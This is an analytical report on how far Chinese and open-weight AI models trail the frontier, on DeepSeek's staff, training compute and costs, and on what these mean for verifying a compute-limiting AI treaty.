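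Tuning to public tests can't fully explain the results, though. K3 came first on Artificial Analysis's version of AutomationBench, which uses private office tasks. In November 2026 a security company tested several models on websites it had built with hidden flaws that no model could have seen in training. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws in every run, more than any of the five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The company ran the models inside its own hacking system, which may have supplied some of the planning that AISI's long attacks require. The test included no model from Anthropic.

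There is also evidence from ordinary use. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, despite the attention it received, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs people pay Anthropic for. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but if customers will use a model in place of a leading one, it is good at more than tests.

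All these comparisons measure a follower's lag from the date a leading company releases a model, but companies sometimes have a better one that they haven't released. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. CAISI tested it and recorded 80 per cent on PortBench, against 42 for GLM-5.2. If a company holds a model back for three months, a follower's lag behind the true frontier is three months longer than it appears from release dates. Followers hold models back too, but perhaps for less time. When Z.ai decided that GLM-5.3 was dangerously good at hacking, it delayed publishing the weights by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

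More recent estimates also differ. A Mozilla report put Chinese open models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months across dozens of tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a cyber version of Epoch's index. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* forecast that the gap might grow to nine months as Chinese laboratories lose access to rented chips and to the outputs of American models. The article also cites Epoch for a gap of six to seven months in "intelligence", but this is probably Barry's figure, which covers only cyber.

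### How large the gap is in capability

How much worse a follower's model is depends on how quickly the leaders are improving as well as on the lag in months. A model four months behind may be far inferior if the leaders are improving quickly, while one a year behind may be nearly as good if they have stalled. Edwards and Emberson found an average difference of 8 ECI points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

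The Artificial Analysis index is more up to date. The June scores below come from yaroslavvb's calculation, the September scores from a repost by The Code, and the November scores from Tom's Hardware.

| 2026 | Best model | Best open-weight model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5, 60 | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro, 54 | 6 |
| June | Claude Fable 5, 60 | GLM-5.2, 51 | 9 |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, 53 | GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, 44 | 9 |
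| November | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 | 18 |

Artificial Analysis revised its index during this period, so scores in different rows can't be compared. Comparing the differences across rows is only slightly safer, because a new mix of tests can widen or narrow them. Tom's Hardware notes that the latest revision added tests on which Chinese models do relatively badly. Still, the 18-point difference is hard to attribute to the revision alone, and it came after Anthropic had released a stronger model.

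Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence came to almost the opposite conclusion in October, finding the best Chinese models only 3 per cent behind, a record low, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). On LiveBench, the benchmark they used, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. A percentage difference in scores is a poor measure of the gap when both models get most of the questions right, because the easy questions make them look alike. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

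CAISI deals with this by estimating the difficulty of each task as well as the capability of each model. It uses a method from educational testing, in which the probability that a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model therefore gains little credit for tasks that every model can do. CAISI then converts the results to a scale on which every 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released one day after GPT-5.5, scored 800 points to GPT-5.5's 1,260, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

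That is a large gap for anyone choosing between the two models, but it matters less for a treaty. Secretly training a model equivalent to V4 Pro would take almost ten times the computing the draft treaty allows, and the result would be about as good as the world's best model of August 2025.

### Large efforts that fell behind

Money and staff have not guaranteed a place at the frontier. The best-known disappointment is Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025. Meta had credited more than 500 people on Llama 3, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said that Llama 4 was training on a cluster of over 100,000 H100 chips. Llama 4 first ranked second on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. But Meta had submitted a version tuned for conversation, and the version it released to the public ranked 32nd. Meta never released Behemoth, the largest model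 in the series.

Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, had been slow even before that. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* traces the lag on WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. Open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, and the first to do so was the largest version of Meta's Llama 3. DeepSeek, a smaller laboratory, followed faster on this test. It produced the first really capable open reasoning model, R1, only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, though R1 was not quite as good.

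Apple had its own model-building team and more than enough money, yet in January 2026 it announced that its next generation of models would be based on Google's Gemini. Large numbers of volunteers haven't been enough either. More than 1,000 researchers joined the BigScience project, which in 2022 published BLOOM, a model about the size of GPT-3. BLOOM took slightly more computing than GPT-3 and came out two years later, but it generally did worse in independent tests.

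Small laboratories have also dropped out, usually with less publicity. 01.AI, a Chinese start-up led by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, released Yi-34B, one of the strongest open models of late 2023. In early 2025 Lee said the company would stop training the largest models, and it turned to building products on other companies' models, including DeepSeek's. Any estimate of a small team's chances should include 01.AI along with DeepSeek and Moonshot.

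After the disappointing Llama 4, Meta spent a year hiring expensively and reorganising its AI teams. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which Epoch AI scores at 155.1, a level the leaders had first reached only two months earlier. A small laboratory might not have had the money to try again after a model as disappointing as Llama 4.

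## Who built DeepSeek's models?

Most of the people who built DeepSeek's models have spent their whole careers in China, and there is almost no sign that any of them had worked at a leading American laboratory. They did have relevant experience, though. Some had already published research that others cited, and DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had been building large clusters of AI chips since 2019.

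### The founder's account

Liang Wenfeng, who founded both High-Flyer and DeepSeek, is the main source of the popular story that young graduates built these models. In May 2023, soon after DeepSeek's launch, a journalist asked him in *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023) whether he would recruit from laboratories such as OpenAI. Liang said that experienced people were the right choice for a short-term goal, but that in the long run he cared more about ability, creativity and enthusiasm. He thought China had plenty of suitable candidates. Most people in High-Flyer's core technical jobs had graduated within the past two years. Liang argued that an experienced person says at once how to do something, while a beginner has to keep trying and may find a method that suits the present problem better.

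Liang gave another interview in July 2024, which appears in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. When the interviewer mentioned Jack Clark's remark that DeepSeek had hired a group of unfathomable geniuses, Liang disagreed. He said his staff were mostly new graduates of top universities, doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year, and people who had graduated a few years earlier. He added that nobody on the team behind DeepSeek-V2, released that May, had returned to China from overseas.

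Liang had a reason to tell the story this way, because he was competing with much larger companies for graduates. The phrase "new graduates" can also mislead, since he was choosing from the best universities in a country of 1.4 billion people. He has since hired more experienced people too. In May 2026, *DeepSeek adds former Jane Street engineer to harness team* (Chow, 2026) reported that DeepSeek's harness team, which writes the software that lets a model act as an agent, had recruited an engineer who used to work at Jane Street, an American trading firm.

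### What the publication records show

Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University compared the popular story with the researchers' publication records. For *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), they collected the names on five DeepSeek papers, from the company's first language model in January 2024 to R1 in January 2025. They looked up each person in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers that records researchers' citation counts and the institutions listed on their papers. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, published their update, *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, which adds the papers on V3.2 and V4.

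| | April 2025 study | June 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only Chinese affiliations | 111 (55 per cent) | 145 (53.5 per cent) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 (24 per cent) | 80 (30 per cent) |
| Authors on every paper | 31 | 31 |
| Of those, with only Chinese affiliations | 14 of the 28 with records | 10 |
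| Median citations, all authors | 249 | 681 |

Most of the American connections were brief. Of the 49 people in the first study who had one, 31 had it for one year, and nine for five years or more. But the researchers who appear on every paper, whom Zegart and Johnston call the Key Team, have more foreign experience on record than their colleagues. In the update, only ten of the 31 Key Team members have no foreign experience on record, compared with more than half of all authors.

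Press accounts of the first study give different totals, mainly because it has three denominators. Zegart and Johnston found 223 names, OpenAlex profiles for 211 of them and affiliations for 201. The Decoder's *US think tank warns of "reverse brain drain" in China's AI sector* compares the 197 authors with a Chinese affiliation to the 211, but the study's figure of 98 per cent is based on the 201. Asia Business Daily's *Hoover Institution at Stanford Analyzes 201 Researchers* mistakenly gives the total as 232. *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base*, Zegart and Johnston's (2025) summary for policymakers, gives 89 per cent instead of 98, probably because somebody swapped the digits.

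The claim that over half of the researchers never left China depends more on the denominator. In the update, 145 people fit that description, which is 54 per cent of those with known affiliations but only 41 per cent of all 356 authors. If the 85 without known affiliations also had purely Chinese careers, the share would be 65 per cent. The higher end of that range is more likely. In the first study, the ten people with a profile but no affiliation had published an average of 4.4 papers each. Zegart and Johnston therefore took them to be junior, and junior staff have had less time to work abroad.

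The update also used a stricter rule for deciding whom to include, so looser counting doesn't explain the growth from 223 to 356 authors. But the rule change makes the Key Team hard to follow from one study to the next. The team has 31 members in both, which isn't evidence that everyone stayed. Luo Fuli, one of the original 31, is missing from V4's list of researchers and engineers, so the update's 31 must include at least one newcomer. Because the Key Team consists of people who appear on all the papers, adding papers can only remove members. The newcomer must therefore have got in because Zegart and Johnston changed how they counted or matched names. The citation figures also suggest a change, since the Key Team's earlier median was 501 in the original study but is roughly 700 in the update.

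### How reliable are the records?

Liang's statement that the V2 team included nobody from overseas is hard to reconcile with these figures. All of the original 31 worked on V2, and the records list a foreign affiliation for half of the 28 people they cover. Liang may have been counting only foreign degrees or jobs, not exchange visits. But many of the listed foreign affiliations are probably wrong.

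OpenAlex uses software to match papers to people, and shared names cause errors here too. According to the study, Liang moved back and forth between China and the United States, but a profile by the research company Exovera (2025) gives him two degrees from Zhejiang University, and the ChinaTalk interview describes a purely local background. The record for another author, Minghua Zhang, includes more than ten years at Stony Brook University, which has long employed an atmospheric scientist of that name. The American institutions linked to DeepSeek's authors include a children's hospital, a fuel-cell manufacturer and Pfizer. A few of these links may be genuine, but a language-model team is very unlikely to have this many medical affiliations.

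These errors mostly make the team look more international than it was, because a false match usually adds an institution to someone's record. The real share of researchers with purely Chinese careers is therefore probably above 54 per cent. The errors are also more likely for people with long publication lists, which may explain some of the difference between the Key Team and everyone else.

False matches would also inflate the citation counts, on which Zegart and Johnston base their main objection to the popular story. They found that the 31 researchers had a median of 501 citations, and concluded that the team was "not so green after all". OpenAI's 265 o1 authors, by comparison, had a median of 338. But this compares only DeepSeek's most committed researchers with everyone on OpenAI's list. The median for all of DeepSeek's authors was 249, lower than OpenAI's.

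The timing of the data collection is also a problem. Zegart and Johnston collected the data in February 2025, when other researchers had been citing DeepSeek's own papers for a year, and everyone in the Key Team had by definition written all five of those papers. Some of those 501 citations may therefore reflect work at DeepSeek rather than a reputation people had before they joined. The update acknowledges this effect for the later rise in citations.

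Liang could still be right even if the counts were perfect. A fifth-year doctoral student can have several hundred citations without ever having held a full-time job. DeepSeek may well have hired young people who were already good researchers but had little experience training very large models.

### Where had they worked before?

For people-based verification, whether someone studied abroad matters much less than whether they had worked at a laboratory that trained frontier models. A year at an American university would not have taught anyone how OpenAI trained GPT-4. The study's list of American institutions has one author with a Google affiliation and none with OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. The Google match could easily be another case of two people sharing a name. OpenAlex only finds employers that people name on their papers, so it would miss an engineer who worked at OpenAI and published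 nothing. Still, if many of DeepSeek's researchers had come from these companies, OpenAlex would probably show the affiliation for at least a few of them.

Researchers who never left China were not necessarily inexperienced, because a career there can include valuable industrial work. Microsoft has run a large research laboratory in Beijing since 1998, and Alibaba was training language models well before DeepSeek existed. Guo Daya, one of the Key Team, did his doctorate jointly at Sun Yat-sen University and Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, where he worked on models that read computer code. (The Hoover study places his time at Microsoft in Britain, probably another error in the records.) Luo Fuli worked on language models at Alibaba's research academy before she joined High-Flyer. Both already had experience in the field when DeepSeek started, but two cases out of 31 don't show how common this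 background was.

DeepSeek's staff could also learn from High-Flyer, which trades shares using computer models. According to 于, High-Flyer set up an AI company in 2019 and then built its first big cluster, Firefly I, which had 1,100 chips and cost about 200 million yuan. Firefly II followed in 2021, with about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips and a budget of a billion yuan. High-Flyer had kept its first few hundred chips in a commercial data centre, but the centre could not handle a larger cluster, so the company built its own server room. Liang said that trading alone would have needed only a few chips, and that he bought the rest out of curiosity about what AI could do.

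When Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023, it was short of people, so he lent it some of High-Flyer's staff. It is unclear how many of High-Flyer's engineers moved to DeepSeek permanently. High-Flyer had been running clusters of 1,000 chips or more for several years, and its engineers had learned from their mistakes in buying, housing and maintaining them. Engineers could gain this experience without working at a frontier laboratory, but few companies had an owner willing to spend over a billion yuan on chips before ChatGPT made the reason obvious.

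Working on trading models hadn't taught DeepSeek's engineers how to prepare trillions of words of text or keep a much larger model stable during training, so they still had to learn both. But people can learn the general skills of running a big cluster in industries that an inspector might never think to check.

### Who left, and who replaced them

At least four of the original 31 have left DeepSeek. *DeepSeek无人创业* (冯, 2026), an article on why so few DeepSeek employees start companies, reports where they went.

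| Researcher | New employer | When |
|---|---|---|
| Luo Fuli | Xiaomi, as head of its MiMo laboratory | November 2025 |
| Wang Bingxuan | Tencent, on its Hunyuan models | Late 2025 |
| Ruan Chong | DeepRoute.ai, a self-driving company, as chief scientist | January 2026 |
| Guo Daya | ByteDance, as one of the leaders of its work on agents | April 2026 |

*DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists its contributors, with an asterisk beside the name of everyone who had left the team. Of the first 16 members of the Key Team in alphabetical order of given name, 12 are on that list without an asterisk. The other four are the people in the table. So a quarter of this group left in little over a year, including Guo, who was one of only four core contributors to an earlier coding model and also a core contributor to R1.

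Departures then slowed. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), published in September, includes a similar list. Of the 45 researchers and engineers with given names from A to H whom the V4 list showed as still at the company, 42 were still there in September. None of the three who had left belonged to the Key Team. This fits 冯's report that very few departures have become public since DeepSeek began raising money from outside investors in 2026.

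Money is one likely reason employees stay. 冯 says that important and long-serving employees now have options on shares in a company worth more than 500 billion yuan, and that investors who might otherwise tempt them away now own part of DeepSeek. The state may also be pressuring employees to stay. The Decoder mentions reports, attributed only to insiders, that some prominent employees have had to hand in their passports.

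DeepSeek has been hiring people much faster than it loses them. Zegart and Johnston counted 107 people in research and engineering on the author list for V2 in May 2024, and 150 on the list for V3 that December. (The V3 report prints 199 names, but two people appear twice, and 47 of the 197 worked only on data annotation or on business and compliance.) CafeF's *Bí ẩn DeepSeek* reports that the research and engineering team had 212 members in early December 2025 and 270 by the release of V4.

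DeepSeek's team seems to have grown even faster since. The A-to-H part of the research and engineering list has 50 names for V4, including people who had left, and 83 for V4.1-Flash in September. If the rest of the list grew at the same rate, the full September list would have about 450 names. Some may be interns or temporary collaborators, but a team of that size would no longer be small. DeepSeek had 150 researchers and engineers when it trained V3, so V3's results are better evidence of what a small team can do.

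### What this means for the qualified pool

DeepSeek shows that the pool of people qualified to train near-frontier models extends well beyond the staff of the leading laboratories. If inspectors had drawn up a watch list in 2022 from the contributor lists of the best models of the time, it would have included hardly anyone who went on to build V3. Scher and colleagues count DeepSeek's staff in their estimate of 5,000, but only because DeepSeek had already succeeded and published its staff's names.

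DeepSeek hired from among the best graduates of a few excellent universities, gave them an unusual amount of computing power, and had them work with engineers who had spent years running clusters. Its success therefore does not show that any group of computer scientists could do the same, and it is hard to say how many could.

In July 2026 Chinese media published remarks that Liang, DeepSeek's founder, had supposedly made to investors. According to Dinheiro Vivo's *DeepSeek diz que computação é maior desvantagem da China face aos EUA*, he said that the main gap between China and the United States was in computing power, and that differences in talent were a consequence of it. This would suggest that capable people are fairly easy to find or train. However, The Business Times' *DeepSeek suspends fundraising after founder’s alleged US-China AI comments go viral* notes that Bloomberg had not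 verified the transcript. A founder asking for money to buy chips would also naturally say that he lacked them.

But 冯 also reports that Liang told investors the greatest risk on the way to human-level AI was failing to keep the team together. He had similarly said in 2024 that DeepSeek's protection against competitors was the know-how its staff had built up, since anyone could copy its published methods. If new graduates could quickly replace these people, he would have little reason to worry about losing them.

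The two positions are compatible if the pool has a small inner group and a much larger outer one. Many talented graduates can become useful within a year or two of joining an experienced team, as Luan also observed, and DeepSeek's rapid growth suggests that it can absorb them in large numbers. Far fewer people can start such a team. DeepSeek has probably added to this inner group, because Luo now runs Xiaomi's laboratory, whose best model in April 2026 tied with Moonshot's on one index. Xiaomi had released its first MiMo model before she took over, however, so its success is not all due to her. An inspector could follow a move as public as hers, but would find it much harder to track everyone she trains.

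No one would have identified High-Flyer from a list of experts before it founded DeepSeek, but its chips had already attracted attention. By May 2023, a Chinese business publication had reported that High-Flyer, a hedge fund, was one of at most five companies in the country that owned more than 10,000 of them.

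## How much computing and money stood behind the small teams?

The final training run for DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1, used chip time worth about $5.6 million. That figure made headlines in January 2025, but it covers only a small part of what DeepSeek needed. The company had access to at least thousands of AI chips, and by one outside estimate its servers cost about $1.6 billion. This matters for verification because someone has to sell, house and power that many chips, even if only a small team trains the model.

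### What the $5.6 million paid for

In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek stated that training took 2.788 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. It priced each hour at $2, roughly what it would cost to rent the chip:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000.

DeepSeek ran 2,048 chips at once, so the run took about eight weeks. It owned the chips, so nobody actually paid this rent.

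DeepSeek also stated that the price left out its earlier research and experiments, a caveat that many news stories dropped. Nathan Lambert warned in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* against treating the cost of the last run as the cost of a frontier model. The missing items are large:

- **Experiments and failed runs.** Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, give the example of multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's method for reducing the memory a model needs during long conversations. It took a whole team several months to develop.
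- **Salaries and data.** Even at an average of $100,000 a year, 150 researchers would cost $15 million, almost three times the price of the run. Somebody also had to collect and clean the training text.
- **The chips themselves.** High-Flyer's second cluster had a budget of a billion yuan, then about $150 million, or more than 25 times the price of the run.

The $5.6 million should therefore be compared with the cost of another final run, not with the billions that American companies raise. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released six months before V3, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. V3 was several times cheaper, which is impressive but far less than a thousandfold saving.

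### How much arithmetic the run took

The rule of thumb used earlier for Arcee's model also works here:

FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D.

Here N is the number of parameters in use and D the number of word fragments in the training data. The six comes from the way training works. When the model predicts the next fragment, each parameter in use takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The software then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust the weights, and this takes about four more. For V3, the result is

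6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each fragment of text. It is a mixture-of-experts model: its designers divided most of the parameters into groups, and each fragment passes through only a few groups. Training would have taken 18 times as much arithmetic if every fragment had passed through all the parameters.

The FLOP and chip-hour figures come from different facts about the run, so we can check one against the other. Together they imply that each chip performed about 330 trillion operations a second, a third or less of an H800's maximum. That rate is normal for a large training run, so there is no reason to suspect that DeepSeek understated the chip-hours.

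The table compares V3 with other models. The figures for DeepSeek's models come from the formula, and the rest are estimates by Epoch AI.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with V3 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.8 times |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | — |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 3 times |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6 times |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 11 times |
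| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 12 times |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 140 times |

The figure for Claude is rough, because Epoch AI inferred it from the model's benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The figure for Llama is much firmer, because Meta published the details. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, noted that Llama 3.1 405B also took 11 times as many chip-hours to train as V3, on about the same amount of text. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every fragment of text, 11 times as many as V3 uses, which accounts for nearly all of the difference.

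### What DeepSeek disclosed about R1 and V4

DeepSeek's first paper on R1, in January 2025, gave no training cost. Patel and colleagues at the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis argued that month that DeepSeek had left out the cost on purpose, because it would have shown that the company had more chips than people thought.

That September, the journal *Nature* published a revised version of the paper that included the cost. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek first spent about 198 hours on 512 H800s training R1-Zero, an experimental model whose answers supplied some of R1's training data. R1 itself took about 80 hours on the same chips. Preparing data took another 5,000 chip-hours, bringing the total to 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000. A Reuters story carried by CTV News mentions only the 80 hours, which account for less than a third of the total chip-hours.

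Turning V3 into R1 took about 5 per cent as many chip-hours as training V3. Patel and colleagues had expected this step to need considerable computing, but they seem to have overestimated it, at least for the final runs. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that the $294,000 for R1 came on top of the roughly $6 million for V3. Together, the two runs used at most about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly below the 4 × 10²⁴ in the notes to MIRI's draft treaty.

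The revised paper again gives the cost of only the successful runs. But it mentions that DeepSeek first tried the method on a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model, using A100 chips. According to Reuters, this was the first time DeepSeek had acknowledged owning any A100s.

The V4 report shows how much DeepSeek's training runs have grown since. Xu and colleagues trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, with 49 billion parameters active for each token, which works out to about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of computing. At V3's speed and price, that would take about 8 million chip-hours and cost $16.5 million. The true total must be higher, because this estimate covers only pre-training. They then trained specialist models for subjects such as mathematics and coding, and trained a single model to imitate them all.

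V4-Flash, the smaller model, took three-quarters as much computing to train as V3. In DeepSeek's own tests, its base version beat V3.2's on most benchmarks, though V3.2 was an improved successor to V3. If those results are right, DeepSeek learned in 16 months to make a better model with less computing.

### How many chips DeepSeek had

The best-known outside estimate comes from Patel and colleagues, who believed in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100. About 10,000 were H800s and 10,000 H100s, which leaves some 30,000 H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with later export rules. They put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and of operating them at $944 million.

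These figures come from SemiAnalysis's own model of the chip market, which outsiders can't easily check. They also cover more than DeepSeek's research. High-Flyer and DeepSeek shared the chips, kept them in several places, and used them for trading, serving customers and training. The 50,000 Hoppers included H20s, which do only about 15 per cent as much arithmetic as an H100, so the whole collection was equivalent to roughly 24,500 H100s.

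The 10,000 H100s are the most disputed part of the estimate. American officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had obtained "large volumes" of H100s after the United States banned their export to China. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s instead. Without the H100s, the estimate falls to about 14,500.

A lower limit on the companies' computing power doesn't depend on any of these claims. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, and High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 A100s in 2021, each about a third as fast as an H100. If the A100s were still running, the two companies had the equivalent of at least 5,200 H100s, or about 35 for each of the 150 researchers and engineers who worked on V3.

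The highest of these estimates is almost five times the lowest, although governments and analysts were watching the laboratory closely. Even a large collection of chips is evidently hard to count once a company has bought it.

### How much computing goes into research

Epoch AI has the best available figures on how much computing a leading company uses before its final training runs. It estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compare this with the spending of two smaller companies, which disclosed their figures before selling shares.

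| Company | Period | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6 per cent |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3 per cent |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 per cent |

The rest went on experiments, artificial training data, and models that the companies never released. The two Chinese totals come directly from the prospectuses, though Z.ai's total leaves out the hardware the company owns. OpenAI's total is less certain because it comes from press accounts of documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, which included forecasts for the last three months of the year. Those accounts put training at $3 billion and research at $1 billion, with the research cost spread over "multiple years" for accounting purposes. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the $1 billion.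 The final runs' share would be 8 per cent if the cost were spread over three years and 12 per cent if it were not spread, so the assumption makes little difference.

The cost of the final runs is also an estimate. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months. For MiniMax, the estimate depends heavily on the video model Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models reduces MiniMax's share to about 12 per cent, but that is too low because the total still includes spending on video research.

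If DeepSeek's spending followed the same pattern, the computing behind V3, including experiments, would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. At $2 an hour per chip, that would pay for 1,400 to 3,300 H800s running nonstop for a year. The calculation is crude, because the percentages cover everything a company trained in a year and not a single model. But even the lowest estimate of how many chips DeepSeek had is well above this range.

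Z.ai and MiniMax had much less to spend than OpenAI, but a lot for their size. Z.ai spent about $330,000 on R&D computing for each member of its R&D staff, and MiniMax spent about $500,000. The leading companies have since greatly increased their budgets. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, although that includes the cost of serving its customers.

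### Can researchers make progress without many chips?

Experiments account for most research computing, but many of the ideas behind today's models began with very little of it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He used the original paper for each one to estimate how much arithmetic the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was. About half needed no more hardware than eight H100s, the finding that Scher cites. About half also needed no more total arithmetic than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model.

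The most important item on his list is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Its inventors tested it on a single machine with eight chips, which together had about a twelfth of the computing power of one H100. V3's final run took about 80,000 times as much arithmetic as all the experiments in their paper.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and most of the later work showing that the ideas still worked in large models. The computing power of the hardware used for a typical innovation has also roughly doubled each year, and if that continues, it will equal about 1,000 H100s by 2028. Researchers with few chips would probably use them more carefully, though, so the original experiments may have used more computing than necessary.

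Another finding makes small-scale research look less promising. Other researchers had estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this reduction in small models by removing innovations and measuring how much worse the models became. They could account for less than a factor of 100, even after adding others' estimates for innovations they hadn't tested.

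Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest improvements in algorithms save more computing as models grow. The kind of network that the transformer replaced needed about 8 times as much computing as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. For the largest models of 2023, they project a 352-fold saving from the first transformers. Another 3.7-fold saving comes from a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88 per cent of the progress they could explain. They conclude that better algorithms have helped developers with large budgets more than those with small ones.

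The 352-fold figure involves a very long extrapolation, because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the number V3 uses for each fragment of text. The general pattern is better supported. Scher cites practitioners who report that many ideas work well in small experiments but disappoint in larger ones. He adds that nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of chips holds back frontier research.

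*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large models, and explores an extreme case in which capability equals the quality of the algorithms, A, multiplied by the training compute, T, until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T² unless more chips are added. But the paper also suggests that researchers may have found ideas suited to large models simply because companies were building ever larger ones. If large training runs were banned, researchers might look for ideas that work well in small models, though nobody knows how many they would find.

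Barnett's and Gundlach's results are compatible, because inventing an algorithm and benefiting from it take different amounts of computing. A small team with eight old chips could have invented the transformer but couldn't have used it to build GPT-4. A hidden group could therefore make useful discoveries, but it would need the support of a government or company with a great many chips to turn them into a near-frontier model.

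### How much hardware a hidden project would need

At the speed DeepSeek achieved, V3's final run would take about 20 years on the 16 chips in the draft treaty's example. Finishing it in one year would take about 320 chips, leaving none for experiments.

Barnett cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and surpassed it with about a sixth of the computing, which fits this trend well. If the trend continues, a team could match V3 at the end of 2026 with a ninth of the computing V3 used. About 35 chips could do that in a year, and the run would fall below the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

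Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to expect a slower decline. Developers were using more computing every year while their algorithms improved, so some of the measured progress may come from the larger scale, and a team with 35 chips would not benefit from that part. A ban on research would slow the decline further if governments could enforce it.

DeepSeek trained V3 with few people, but it also had one of the largest collections of AI chips in China. Its example is therefore most relevant to a government that already controls several thousand chips and wants to use them secretly, because it shows that a small staff could be enough. It is much less relevant to a group that has the experts but not the chips. Arcee, whose final run was less than half the size of V3's, is closer to that situation, and its model was probably well behind the leaders.

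## Is low-level systems engineering the scarce skill?

Systems engineering here means the networking and low-level software that let thousands of chips train one model together. DeepSeek was unusually good at it, and perhaps 20 to 60 people did this work for V3. Few organisations could have matched DeepSeek in 2024. The skill has become less of a bottleneck since February 2025, when DeepSeek published much of its code. Other teams began adapting it within days. But DeepSeek wrote that code for Nvidia's chips, and moving to Huawei's has taken its engineers more than a year.

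### Why chips wait for one another

V3 is too big for one chip. Its 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, while an H800 chip holds 80. Training also needs a lot of extra memory for intermediate results. Engineers therefore spread the model over many chips, and each chip sits idle while it waits for results from others.

The eight chips inside a server exchange data through NVLink, Nvidia's own link, and the servers exchange data through InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) describes how DeepSeek's engineers designed the model around the limits of this hardware. To comply with American export rules, Nvidia had cut the H800's NVLink speed from the H100's 900 gigabytes a second to 400. It did not reduce the speed of the arithmetic used in training, so the H800 could calculate as quickly as an H100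 but often had to wait longer for data.

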